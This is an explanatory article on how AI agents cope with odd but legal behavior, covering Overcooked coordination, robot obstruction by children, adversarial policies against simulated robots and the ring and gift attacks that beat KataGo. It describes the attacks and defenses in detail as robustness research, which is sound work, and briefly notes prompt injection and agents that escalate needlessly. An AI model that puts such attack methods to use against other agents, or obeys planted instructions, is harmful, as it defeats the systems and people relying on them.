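# How AI Agents Should Respond to Strange but Permitted Behavior

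## What counts as strange but permitted behavior, and who produces it?

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions toward a goal, such as a game-playing program, a shop robot, a driverless car, or a language model with access to tools like a booking system. Most agents work among people and other agents, and developers can train an agent on only a small part of what those others might do. Sooner or later, someone breaks no rule but acts in a way the agent didn't encounter in training. For example, a customer wanders off the subject halfway through a booking, or a child stands in front of a robot and won't move. The agent then has to interpret the behavior and decide how to respond, without knowing whether the person is harmless, needs help, or is looking for a weakness.

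A *co-player* is any person or other agent whose actions affect the outcome of the agent's task, whether they are helping, competing or just passing by. A *policy* is the rule, usually learned, by which an agent picks an action from what it has observed. *Permitted* behavior stays within the rules that govern the setting, such as the rules of a game, the law or the terms of a service. Behavior is *out-of-distribution* when it is unlike what the agent met in training, or unlikely under the agent's model of other people. Because this depends on the agent, an act that every human present finds ordinary can still be out-of-distribution for it.

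### The partner who stands still

Much of the research uses Overcooked-AI, a cooking game that Carroll, Shah and colleagues adapted from a commercial video game in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving point. Each delivery earns both players 20 points, so neither can gain at the other's expense. At each timestep, a player can move up, down, left or right, interact with whatever is in front of them, or do nothing. Researchers still use the game, with small changes. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), a study of what people prefer in an AI partner, each delivery earns 1 point and a game runs for 1,000 timesteps, so raw scores from different studies can't be compared directly.

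A partner can stand still for any length of time without breaking the rules, because doing nothing is one of the six legal actions. The partner may be thinking, away from the keyboard, teasing the agent, or testing how it reacts. The partner may also be trying to move and failing, since under the rules in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024), two players who try to enter the same square both stay where they are. The agent can't tell from position alone whether it is blocking the partner or the partner has left the keyboard.

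Carroll and colleagues trained simulated humans on recordings of real players. These simulated players sometimes got stuck repeating one action indefinitely, such as walking into each other. This happened often enough that the team had to add a rule that made a simulated player act at random after three or more timesteps in the same position.

A strange partner can also leave the kitchen in a strange state. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) separates odd partners from odd states of the world, such as a counter covered in plates that nobody needs. An agent can usually deal with stray plates by looking at the current kitchen, but it needs some memory of the last several moments to recognize that a partner has gone away.

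### Where the border runs

Some behavior is similar to strange but permitted behavior but calls for a different response. Rule-breaking is the clearest example. *Too good to be true* (2024) reports experiments in which 21 people took cookies from an unattended robot without its permission, which the researchers recorded as theft. Eight people repeatedly pressed the robot's power button, which is harder to classify because nobody had invited them to touch the robot, but pressing a button is not stealing. When the robot told people not to touch it, most were amused and touched it more, until the experimenters stepped in.

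Tampering with sensors is a separate matter because it falsifies what the agent observes. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the distinction with driving and trading. Pedestrians can change what a car's camera records by moving in front of it, but they cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building vanish. A trader can send orders to an exchange but cannot alter another trader's orders in the data feed. When behavior is strange but permitted, the agent's sensors are accurate. If the kitchen display shows a motionless partner, the partner really is motionless, and better security on the display would not help.

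Language-model agents also face prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page, email or file so that an agent reading it for information will obey them as commands. Whoever planted the instructions has no authority to give the agent orders. A customer who types bizarre requests into the chat window, however, is using the channel the operator opened for customers, and the operator's terms determine what that customer may ask for.

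Whether strange behavior is permitted depends on the rules, and the same act can win under one set of rules and lose under another. Gleave and colleagues worked with simulated humanoid robots in several contests. In one, a blocker wins whenever the runner fails to reach the finish line, so a blocker that lies on the ground all game is playing legally and can win. In their sumo contest, a player that falls over loses. An earlier version of the sumo game called it a tie if a player fell before the opponent touched it, but Gleave's team changed that rule.

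Outside games, several sets of rules may apply at once. Improbable Research's *Little Kids versus (slightly bigger) Robots* (2015) quotes researchers who studied children around a robot in a Japanese shopping mall and defined abuse as frequently repeated offences against the robot's role or its human-like features. The researchers counted persistently obstructing the robot's path as abuse. But shoppers are ordinarily free to stand in a mall corridor, and the mall's managers, the robot's owner and a child's parents might each set different limits. An agent that treats whatever inconveniences it as a violation will mistake permitted behavior for rule-breaking.

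### Four sources of oddity

*Confusion* may well be the most common source. The co-player does not know what is going on or what the agent can do. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) draws on marketing research and real chat logs to list customer behaviors that are difficult for language-model agents to deal with. One is asking for services that do not exist, such as a window seat from a train-booking system that has no seat option. In the kitchen, the confused partner is a newcomer who has not yet learned that soup needs a dish.

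*Play* is acting oddly for its own sake, as when the partner freezes because it is funny to watch the other cook hesitate. *Probing* is acting oddly to find out how the agent reacts or where it fails. A thief may probe, but curious people and the agent's developers do too. Knott and colleagues played against their agents in deliberately unusual ways to find situations worth testing.

The last source is *unusual but honest circumstances*. The co-player knows what to do and means to do it, but something gets in the way. The co-player's connection may drop, or the agent itself may be standing in the only passage. Shim's team found a version of this in chat logs, where people send messages before they have finished typing them. If an agent receives only "I want to res", the user sent the message by accident, and the rest of the reservation request will probably follow.

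The most direct evidence on motives comes from the mall study in Osaka, which used a remotely operated Robovie 2. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, the robot asked anyone in its way to step aside and moved off in the opposite direction if they did not. Children blocked it on purpose, mostly when they were in groups with no adult nearby, and some went on to hit and kick it. Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues then asked children why they had done it, and obtained valid interviews from 23 children aged five to nine over 13 days. Most had acted out of curiosity about the robot's reactions or because they enjoyed it. Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024), in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse*, list peer pressure as another common answer. Seventy-four percent of the children called the robot human-like, 13 percent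 called it machine-like, and about half thought it could perceive what they were doing to it.

These findings are limited because Nomura's team interviewed only children whose behavior had become serious and included physical contact. A child who stepped in front of the robot once and laughed is not among the 23. The reasons are also self-reports from young children whom an adult had just asked about kicking a robot. Still, doing something to a robot to see how it reacts is probing, and these children did it to amuse themselves. An agent that treated every probe as the start of an attack would have misread most of them.

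Such play can also escalate into abuse. *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children* (Yamada, Kanda and Tomita, 2023) traces how children go from first meeting a robot to kicking and punching it, in four stages: approach, mild abuse, physical abuse and severe abuse. In 12 hours of recordings covering 522 children, a child was more likely to begin mild or physical abuse when another child was already doing the same. These are correlations, and children who arrive together may simply be alike. But they suggest that blocking a robot means something different when a child does it in a crowd than when a child does it alone, and that permitted behavior can turn into rule-breaking within a single encounter.

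The agent usually doesn't need to know why the other cook is motionless. If the partner is away, teasing or testing, the agent should keep making soup, and if the partner is thinking, the agent loses little by doing so. The exception is a partner who can't move because the agent is in the way. The agent can check for this by stepping aside, which takes a move or two.

### Why a motionless partner is strange to a trained agent

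A *best response* is the policy that earns the most against a given co-player. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, write it as

BR(π₋ᵢ) = argmax over πᵢ of Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

where πᵢ is the agent's policy, π₋ᵢ is the co-player's policy, and Uᵢ is the total reward the agent can expect when the two meet, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. The co-player's policy appears on both sides, so no policy is best in general. With a partner who reliably brings onions, the best response may be to fetch dishes. With a partner who never moves, it is to do both jobs.

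Developers often train agents by *self-play*, in which an agent plays against or alongside copies of itself. How well this prepares it for strangers depends on the kind of game. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, each copy benefits from finding the other's weaknesses, so training keeps exposing and repairing them. In a cooperative game, exposing a partner's weakness would lower the reward the copies share, and Lauffer and colleagues point out that self-play therefore avoids such weaknesses without fixing them. In a cooking game, for example, a copy that stood idle would lower both cooks' score, so training removes idling, and the finished agent has little experience of a partner who idles.

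Mistakes by the other side also have different consequences in competitive and cooperative games. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small games in which the AI moves first and a human second. In the competitive game, the AI plans for the worst and picks the branch where a skilled opponent would hold it to 3 points. The human blunders, and the AI gets 7. In the cooperative game, the AI picks the branch where a skilled partner would earn them both 8 points. The human makes a mistake there too, and both get 1, the lowest score available.

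Learned policies do not follow this logic exactly, but they come fairly close when an opponent simply stays still. Gleave and colleagues tested their trained robots against a limp opponent that exerted no force. It won less than 1 percent of games in sumo and in the blocking game. In a penalty shootout, limp or randomly moving opponents won as often as 30 to 50 percent of the time, but the goalkeeper in that game wins whenever the kicker misses, so some of those wins may have had nothing to do with the strange behavior. In most of these games, behaving unlike the training opponents was not enough to beat an agent. Strange behavior optimized against a particular agent is far more dangerous.

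### Two opposite errors

An agent that carries on as though nothing were unusual can end up exploited or unsafe. Cases range from mild, like the cook who waits forever for onions, to serious, like a robot that keeps rolling toward a child who will not move.

It can also go wrong through *paranoia*, which means responding to harmless oddity as if it were hostile. Paranoia can be measured by the service, time or cooperation lost to the response. The mall researchers' escape system comes close to an example. According to IEEE Spectrum, it estimated the chance of abuse from the length of the interaction, how crowded the area was, and whether the people nearby were taller or shorter than 1.4 meters. When the risk was high, the robot headed for a crowd or a taller person, and abuse fell. But Nishiwaki and colleagues note that the robot is not doing its job while it is escaping. A system that sorts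 people by height will also sometimes avoid children who are behaving well.

In software, the same harm often takes the form of needless *escalation*, which means passing a decision to a human or another system. Shim and colleagues dropped eight of 165 customer-service tasks from one of their tests because the correct answer was to transfer the customer to a human. Agents facing difficult customers asked for transfers so often that a correct one showed little about their performance. Those agents may have been stuck rather than suspicious, but the customer has to wait in both cases. People can be too suspicious as well. *Too good to be true* reports that they turn down free gifts from robots "because they infer bad intentions."

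*Graceful handling* avoids both errors. The agent stays safe, keeps the task going where possible, and returns to normal once the oddity ends. An observer can check each part separately. Suppose the partner in a 1,200-timestep game stands still for the first half and then plays properly. Suppose also that one cook working alone makes five soups in 600 timesteps and two together make nine. Both soup counts are illustrative, though the first is close to what Carroll's team estimated for one person working alone in their most cramped kitchen, which was about 11 soups in a full game.

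| Agent's response | Soups, partner still | Soups, partner back | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes over, then shares the work again | 5 | 9 | 280 |
| Waits for the partner | 0 | 9 | 180 |
| Takes over and never relies on the partner again | 5 | 5 | 200 |

Judging by the total alone would rank the distrustful cook above the patient one and hide that they fail at different times and need different repairs. The standard also has to account for what is possible. One of the original kitchens divides the work so that neither player can serve a soup alone. If the partner stands still there, the agent can't serve any soup, so the fair test is how quickly it starts again when the partner moves.

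Designers can easily neglect how long a robot takes to return to normal behavior after it displays anger. Nishiwaki and colleagues gave their robot an anger level between 0 and 100 that rises by 2 points for each second of obstruction and falls by half a point for each second without it, because human anger also rises faster than it fades. The robot behaves normally below 65, and it needs 70 undisturbed seconds to fall to that level from the maximum. In a laboratory, the angriest of the three displays they tried reduced how often children blocked the robot. But if the anger level carried over from one child to the next, a child who walked up a minute after the obstruction ended could meet a robot still displaying anger, without knowing why.

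## Why do agents that beat champions lose to odd but legal play?

Competitive self-play removes many, but not all, of an agent's weaknesses. A copy of the agent can exploit a mistake only in situations that the two reach, and strong players who play alike reach a fairly narrow range of situations.

The training of KataGo, a leading open-source program for the board game Go, shows where the gaps come from. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes KataGo's neural network, whose two main outputs for any board position are a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, the program also searches ahead, using the network to choose which continuations to examine and to evaluate the resulting positions. During training, KataGo plays a game against itself, and the training software then adjusts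 the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's move choices and its win estimates come closer to the game's result. The adjusted network plays the next games, and the process repeats.

The network is corrected only on positions from games between copies of itself. If neither copy steers toward a certain kind of position, the network sees few examples of it, and wrong estimates of such positions can persist through a lot of training. Searching ahead is of limited help because the search relies on the same network. When the network rates a dangerous continuation as harmless, the search barely explores it.

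Go programmers knew of this weakness before anyone attacked KataGo. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes a composed Go problem that modern programs all failed, although self-play had made them extremely good at ordinary games. KataGo's developer spent a week training the program on that one problem, using 28 GPUs.

An idealized form of self-play ends in a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by switching. In a zero-sum game, no opponent can exploit such a strategy. Real training may instead settle where no small change helps either copy of the agent, even though a very different style of play would easily beat it. Finding that style requires a search from a different starting point.

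### Winning while lying on the ground

Gleave and colleagues trained an *adversarial policy*, a policy that learns to make one particular agent fail using only permitted actions. They froze one of the simulated robots described earlier, the victim, so that it could no longer learn. This turned the two-player game into a one-player problem, because the victim now behaved like a predictable part of the surroundings. The adversary started from scratch and earned a reward only for winning. It trained for 20 million timesteps, less than 3 percent of the training its victims had received.

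In the blocking game, the adversary dropped to the ground in a contorted posture and stayed there, and the runner fell over without any contact. The adversary never learned to block, but it won 86 percent of games against this runner, while a normal blocker won 47 percent.

To test whether the adversary's posture caused the losses, the researchers replaced the runner's information about its opponent's position with a fixed, typical value. This "masked" runner could no longer observe the adversary and won 99 percent of games against it, which shows that the runner had always been physically able to win. But masking also made the runner worse against the normal blocker, which won 78 percent of games instead of 47.

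A more selective defense would ignore the opponent only when something looks wrong. The team's measurements of activity inside the victims' networks suggest that this is difficult, because an alarm based on them would also go off for strange but harmless opponents. The team fitted a statistical model to the activity that a normal opponent produced, then used it to calculate how probable the activity was against other opponents. The adversary produced the least probable activity, but an opponent moving at random came close, even though it almost never beat the runner. In the humanoid sumo game, even some ordinary opponents produced activity as improbable as random movement did.

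The attack also had limits. In sumo, where falling means losing, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim toppled over in 88 percent of games while trying to tackle it. But the adversary won only 62 and 45 percent of games against the other two victims, less than the best ordinary opponents did. The attack worked much less well when both players had four-legged bodies. Gleave's team attributes this to the adversary having fewer joint positions with which to influence its victim, 15 instead of 24. That may be right, though a four-legged robot is also harder to knock over.

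Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87 percent to around 10. A runner retrained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against a normal blocker, so the team tried training against both. The normal blocker then won 57 percent of games, still more than before the retraining. When the researchers attacked the retrained runners again, they found new adversaries that won at least as often as the first one. These blocked the runner by lying where it would trip over them.

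### The passing attack and the scoring objection

The robots were not champion-level players, so their failures might have reflected a general lack of skill. Wang and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, normally 19 lines by 19. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass, and the player who controls more of the board wins. KataGo's strength depends partly on its number of *visits*, which are roughly the steps its search spends exploring continuations before each move. The team estimates that at 4,096 visits it is already much stronger than the best human players.

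The adversary played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not give the adversary the network's internal settings. An untrained adversary would have learned little from playing a strong version of KataGo, so the researchers started with early, weak versions and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

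Their first successful attack took 20.4 days of computing on a single V100 graphics processor, or 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search. The adversary secured one corner and left scattered stones in the large area that KataGo controlled. KataGo appeared to have won, and it passed. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and the adversary won on score.

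Passing was a real mistake under the rules KataGo was playing by. The experiment used Tromp-Taylor rules, a scoring system for computer Go that leaves the scattered stones on the board, so KataGo got no points for the territory around them. In a game between people, the players would agree that those stones were dead and remove them, and KataGo would win by a wide margin. A Go player might reasonably object that the loss is therefore a trick of scoring, but Wang's team replies that KataGo had trained under Tromp-Taylor rules and that they had set it to use them.

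That is a fair answer, but it doesn't settle whether the attack reveals anything about KataGo's understanding of Go. The team's next experiment is more convincing. They added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and the passing adversary then lost all 1,000 games. Another adversary, trained against this patched version, found a different weakness, unrelated to how players count dead stones.

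### The ring of stones

The new adversary begins by building a small group inside territory where KataGo is strong. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills the empty points next to it. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, KataGo has many opportunities to save the ring and takes none of them. Its estimated chance of winning stays above 99 percent for most of the game. Often it collapses only one move before the capture, too late to save the stones.

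This "cyclic" attack won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, though no human could expect to beat that program in an even game. The researchers ran the test without the passing patch to make sure the patch had not caused the weakness. Training the adversary took a substantial amount of computing: 2,223 GPU days, or about 14 percent of what had gone into KataGo.

More search made KataGo harder to beat, but it still lost most games to the adversary. The adversary won 82 percent of games when KataGo made a million visits per move and 72 percent at ten million, although each figure comes from only 50 games. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

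The adversary plays Go so poorly that Wang, a self-described weak amateur, can beat it. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats Wang. A developer who ranks agents by playing them against one another may assume that whatever beats the strongest agent must be even stronger, and so see little reason to test against an opponent that loses to beginners.

Other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves. A person can adapt better. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method from game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine free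 stones at the start, an advantage that would normally make a professional almost certain to win. Other players have since used cyclic attacks to beat several more programs.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, attributes the weakness to missing experience. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the research team's plain-language account of its later work, he writes that ordinary fights between large groups occur often enough in self-play for the network to learn them decently. Rings are rare, he says, and what the network learns from ordinary fights does not carry over to them well enough. *Go has been un-solved*, a LessWrong forum discussion, gives some support for this. After a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's training games began with rings already on the board, its predictions in many ring positions changed dramatically within two months. Such positions must have been far rarer in its earlier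 training.

### Three attempts at a repair

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested whether developers could stop Go programs from losing to odd but legal play. Go should be an easy place to succeed because the programs are far better than people, an attacker has only a limited set of legal moves, and a novice can defend against the cyclic attack once a person explains it.

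The first defense came from KataGo's developers, who since December 2022 had started a small share of self-play games from hand-picked positions with rings. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary, but new adversaries beat them, some with larger, oblong rings. Tseng's team also found a *gift attack*, which uses no ring and won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. They estimate that KataGo is superhuman at 64 visits or more. Training the gift adversary took 6 percent as much computing as training the network it beat.

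In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one back. The capture would recreate an earlier board position, which Go's "superko" rule forbids, and the delay brings one of the adversary's dead groups back to life. KataGo had trained with superko rules, and its network receives a marker on moves that they forbid. Wu explains this failure differently from the ring failure. Similar shapes do appear in normal games, where they are harmless, and superko almost never affects the best move. Wu found that the network's outputs for these positions did not change with the version of the superko rule in force. His best guess is that the network learned a pattern that is nearly always right and missed the rare exception. An agent can therefore also fail in positions that look familiar. The gift mistake is only two or three moves deep, and extra search fixes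 it more easily than it fixes the ring mistake.

For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each round they trained KataGo partly against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. Each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95 percent of games against the adversary it had practiced on, at 256 visits. But the last adversary still beat the last defender in 42 percent of games at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing, won 81 percent of games at 512 visits by building a long, loose ring. Its win rate fell to 4 percent at 4,096 visits, so the repeated training had given some protection.

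The third defense changed the network's design. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs used convolutional networks, which analyze the board by combining information from small neighborhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local test for whether a group is safe, and that this test fails on big rings. Tseng's team trained a Go program with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached roughly the level of top human players at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary beat it in only 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits, but after further training, the adversary won 78 percent at 65,536 visits.

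The results for cyclic attacks, from Wang and colleagues, Tseng and colleagues and *Beyond the Board*, are as follows:

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---:|---:|
| KataGo 2022, no defense against rings | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo 2022, no defense against rings | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo May 2023, hand-picked positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo May 2023, hand-picked positions | 100,000 | 17.5% |
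| KataGo December 2023, hand-picked positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo December 2023, hand-picked positions | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo May 2024, hand-picked positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The table shows that every defended program could still be beaten by an attacker that had trained against it. It cannot show that KataGo got worse between December 2023 and May 2024, because the attackers and the computing power behind them differ from one program to the next.

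Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since an opponent of identical strength and habits gives the network little reason to explore. Their experiments are consistent with this but do not establish it. They ruled out convolutional networks as the sole cause, but they did not train a comparable program without self-play. They also acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might do better. The computing needed for practice is another obstacle. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so the defender trained against only a handful of the many possible rings.

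### KataGo in 2026

The well-known ring attack no longer works against KataGo, according to Nate Morse, a Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed in *Go Lives* in August 2026. Morse says the developers trained KataGo on the positions it misjudged. He also believes that it has many other weaknesses, most of them harder for people to understand.

The interview followed a match in July in which Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one. Shin started each game with a two-stone handicap in his favor, worth about 18 points. According to Morse, he did not use the adversarial strategy. He won by playing excellent Go and keeping the position simple enough to protect his lead.

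KataGo has also begun using transformers. Its public training log records the first official release with transformer support in July 2026 and the first transformer networks in the main training run in August. The strongest network with a reliable rating is now a transformer. These networks play better, but the vision transformer that Tseng's team trained gives little reason to expect that the new design alone removes the weakness to rings. Morse's remark about the well-known attack doesn't settle the matter either, because every defense in the table could handle the attack its developers already knew about, and the failures came when somebody trained a new one.

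### Oddity by search and oddity by chance

These experiments measure something quite different from how an agent copes with the strange people it happens to meet. If U(π, σ) is the score that an agent with policy π can expect against a co-player with policy σ, there are two quantities to keep apart:

Average score = E[U(π, σ)], with σ drawn from the co-players the agent actually meets

Worst-case score = min U(π, σ), over every σ that the rules permit

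Testers can estimate an agent's average performance by watching it play with a representative sample of co-players. They cannot find its worst case that way, because the most damaging co-player may be one in a billion. They have to search for damaging co-players instead, and the true worst case is at least as bad as the worst they find. If the search finds no successful attack, the agent may be safe or the search may have been too weak.

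Odd play trained against a particular agent can beat it far more often than other odd play. In the blocking game, the limp opponent almost never won and the adversary usually did, though both would look equally absurd to a spectator. Millions of timesteps of practice had selected the adversary's behavior for making this runner fall.

Evidence from Go also suggests that strange play alone seldom beats a strong agent. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang's team knows of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before its attacks. But some weaknesses can be exploited without a trained opponent. One of the team's simple scripted opponents, which had no training, won almost half its games as white against KataGo without the passing patch.

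A rare weakness can also become a common one without any change in the agent. Suppose one opponent in 10,000 plays the ring attack by accident and always wins. The agent's overall win rate drops by at most 0.01 percentage points, too little for an ordinary test to detect. If the attack becomes famous and one opponent in ten tries it, the drop could approach 10 points. These numbers are illustrative, but people did learn the ring attack from published games and use it against programs that the researchers had never trained against. Keeping an agent's network secret offers limited protection if attackers can practice on a similar one.

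The Go results are strong evidence that excellent average performance does not guarantee a tolerable worst case. They are weak evidence about a customer who types something peculiar or a child who stands in a robot's way, because neither has played thousands of games against a frozen copy of the agent. The results also don't favor suspicion as a response. An amateur facing the ring attack only needs to notice that the ring is running out of empty points and save it, whatever the opponent intends. KataGo misjudged the board, and treating every unusual move as hostile would not have corrected that.

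Gleave's team chose zero-sum games because in a shared task such as driving, even the best possible policy may be exploitable. A driver has to rely on others to stay in their lanes and will sometimes be harmed when they don't. This complicates adversarial training for cooperative agents, since a partner who is free to ruin the task can make any agent fail, even one with no flaw to fix.

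## What goes wrong when agents trained with copies of themselves work with people?

Cooperative agents can also fail with partners who are trying to help. The cause is often a *convention*, a choice between equally good options that works only if both sides choose the same one. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, use the example of two agents that meet head-on and must pass each other. They pass if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left, but collide if one keeps right and the other keeps left.

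Suppose that passing earns 1 point and colliding earns 0. An agent that practices with a copy of itself soon settles on one side, because whichever side it happens to favor early on pays better once the copy favors it too. If another developer trains a second agent the same way, that agent is as likely to settle on left as on right. *Cross-play* means pairing agents that never trained together. With π and π′ as the two agents' policies and U as the expected score, as before:

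Self-play score = U(π, π) = 1

Cross-play score = E[U(π, π′)] = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

Cooperation differs from Go here because neither agent has made a mistake. KataGo misjudged rings, an error that a suitable opponent could expose. Keeping right is a good policy, and more self-play only confirms it, since both copies would lose a point if one tried the other side.

The gap can be much wider in practice. Coordination Ring, an Overcooked kitchen, is a loop that cooks can walk clockwise or counterclockwise. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, trained ten self-play agents in this kitchen from different random starting points. The agents averaged 287 points with their own copies and 41 with one another. In another task, four agents had to spread out to four destinations, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. The average fell from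 990 with copies to 77 without them.

### Agents in the kitchen with people

Carroll and colleagues measured how such agents do with human partners. They recorded pairs of people playing about 16 games in each of five kitchens, split the recordings in half, and trained one simulated human on each half. They used one as a training partner and kept the other for testing.

They compared three main agents. The first learned by self-play. The second learned in a population of three agents that trained in every possible pairing, with altered copies of the best agent replacing the worst. The third, a human-aware agent, usually started with self-play and gradually switched to practicing with the simulated human. Agents that practiced with a competent simulated human from the start tended to leave all the work to that partner.

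The self-play and population agents did very well with agents like themselves and much worse with the test partner. They struggled to match even a program that imitated people. The test partner's clumsiness doesn't fully explain their low scores, because an agent that had trained with that partner scored far higher with it. The human-aware agent came closer to that agent's score.

The researchers then recruited 60 people online. Each person played all five kitchens with one type of agent, for 400 timesteps per game. The human-aware agent did better than the self-play agent, a statistically significant difference (p = .01), and it also beat the population agent. But its advantage was smaller than in simulation, and in some kitchens it was only about level with the better of the other two agents.

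The team also describes typical failures, which it labels as speculation based on watching the games. In the ring, self-play agents usually expected traffic in one direction. They kept bumping into anyone coming the other way until that person moved. In a kitchen with two pots, the agent used only the top one and waited for the human to deliver the soup from it while the human was busy filling the other. In the smallest kitchen, the agent stuck to one route to the serving point even when someone was standing in it.

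People learned to expect these habits and moved out of the agents' way. The simulated human could not learn, which may be why the agents' failures looked worse in simulation.

It is less clear why practice with a simulated human helped. The simulated human behaved more randomly than a self-play partner, so the agent may have benefited from seeing more situations, whether or not its partner resembled a person. Carroll's team thought this explanation unlikely, but later results have made it more plausible.

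### Scrambling the conventions

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, kept self-play but stopped the copies from agreeing on arbitrary choices. They worked mainly with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. Players give each other hints about color or number and try to play cards in the right order, for at most 25 points. Agents trained with ordinary self-play turn these hints into private codes. One agent hinted a certain color to mean "discard your first card", but its partner from another training run took the hint to mean "play your second card".

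Other-play works as follows:

1. List the game's symmetries, which are relabelings that leave the game unchanged. In Hanabi, the developer can swap the colors in any way, because the rules treat all five alike.
2. Before each training game, choose a random relabeling for each copy separately, so that one copy's red may be the other's blue.
3. Let the copies play, and adjust the policy toward whatever raises their shared score.
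4. Repeat with new relabelings.

A code that gives red a special meaning now fails, because the partner may receive the hint as blue. The policy that training looks for is

π* = argmax over π of E[U(π, φ(π))]

where φ is a randomly chosen relabeling and φ(π) is the same policy with its labels swapped.

Hu's team illustrates the effect with ten levers. Two strangers each choose a lever and earn points only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Each self-play agent settles on one of the nine, so two strangers match about one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. Agents trained with other-play choose the tenth lever, the only one a stranger can single out, and earn 0.9.

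Other-play can't solve the corridor problem, where neither side stands out. Every policy there scores one half when paired with a relabeled copy of itself. People manage because they know the local custom or watch each other, but other-play is designed to ignore custom.

In Hanabi, the basic self-play agents averaged 23.97 points with their own copies but 2.52 in cross-play, where they were paired with agents from separate training runs. Other-play raised the cross-play score to 15.32. The best version, which also practiced predicting which cards were safe to play or discard, scored 22.07 in cross-play.

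Twenty members of a board game club played one game with the best other-play agent and one with an earlier self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Three mistakes end a game early, which happened in 45 percent of games with the other-play agent and 85 percent of games with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. A high cross-play score with such similar agents is therefore weak evidence that an agent will work well with people.

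Other-play also needs a list of symmetries, and finding them is computationally hard, as Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. They instead trained a chain of agents in which each learns to respond to the one below it. Hu's team had tried this and never scored above 2.5 points in cross-play, but Cui's team trained all the levels at the same time and got competitive results. In *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), the software learns the symmetries itself, including some that go beyond relabeling.

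### Practicing with good and bad cooks

A developer can also leave the conventions alone and train an agent with partners that follow many different ones. Strouse and colleagues call their version *fictitious co-play*:

1. Train 32 agents by self-play from different random starting points, so that they can settle on different conventions.
2. Keep three versions of each: untrained, half-trained and finished. This gives 96 partners with a wide range of skill.
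3. Freeze these partners.
4. Train a new agent with a randomly chosen partner in each game. The new agent has to adjust to its partners, since they can't adjust to it.

Practicing with unskilled partners was essential. When paired with a simulated human, an agent trained with the full method averaged 10.6 deliveries per game, while one that had practiced only with fully trained partners averaged 4.7. When paired with an untrained partner, they averaged 8.6 and 1.0. Also varying the partners' network designs brought no further improvement.

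Strouse's team then had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with several agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered the most soup, and people preferred it to each of the alternatives. One alternative had trained with a simulated human, as Carroll's human-aware agent had. This suggests that variety in training partners can replace human data, and supports the explanation that Carroll's team doubted. But Strouse's simulated humans were based on only five recorded games per kitchen, compared with about 16 in Carroll's study, so they may have been poor imitations.

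Some participants described the same breakdowns that Carroll's team had seen. One wrote that certain partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way."

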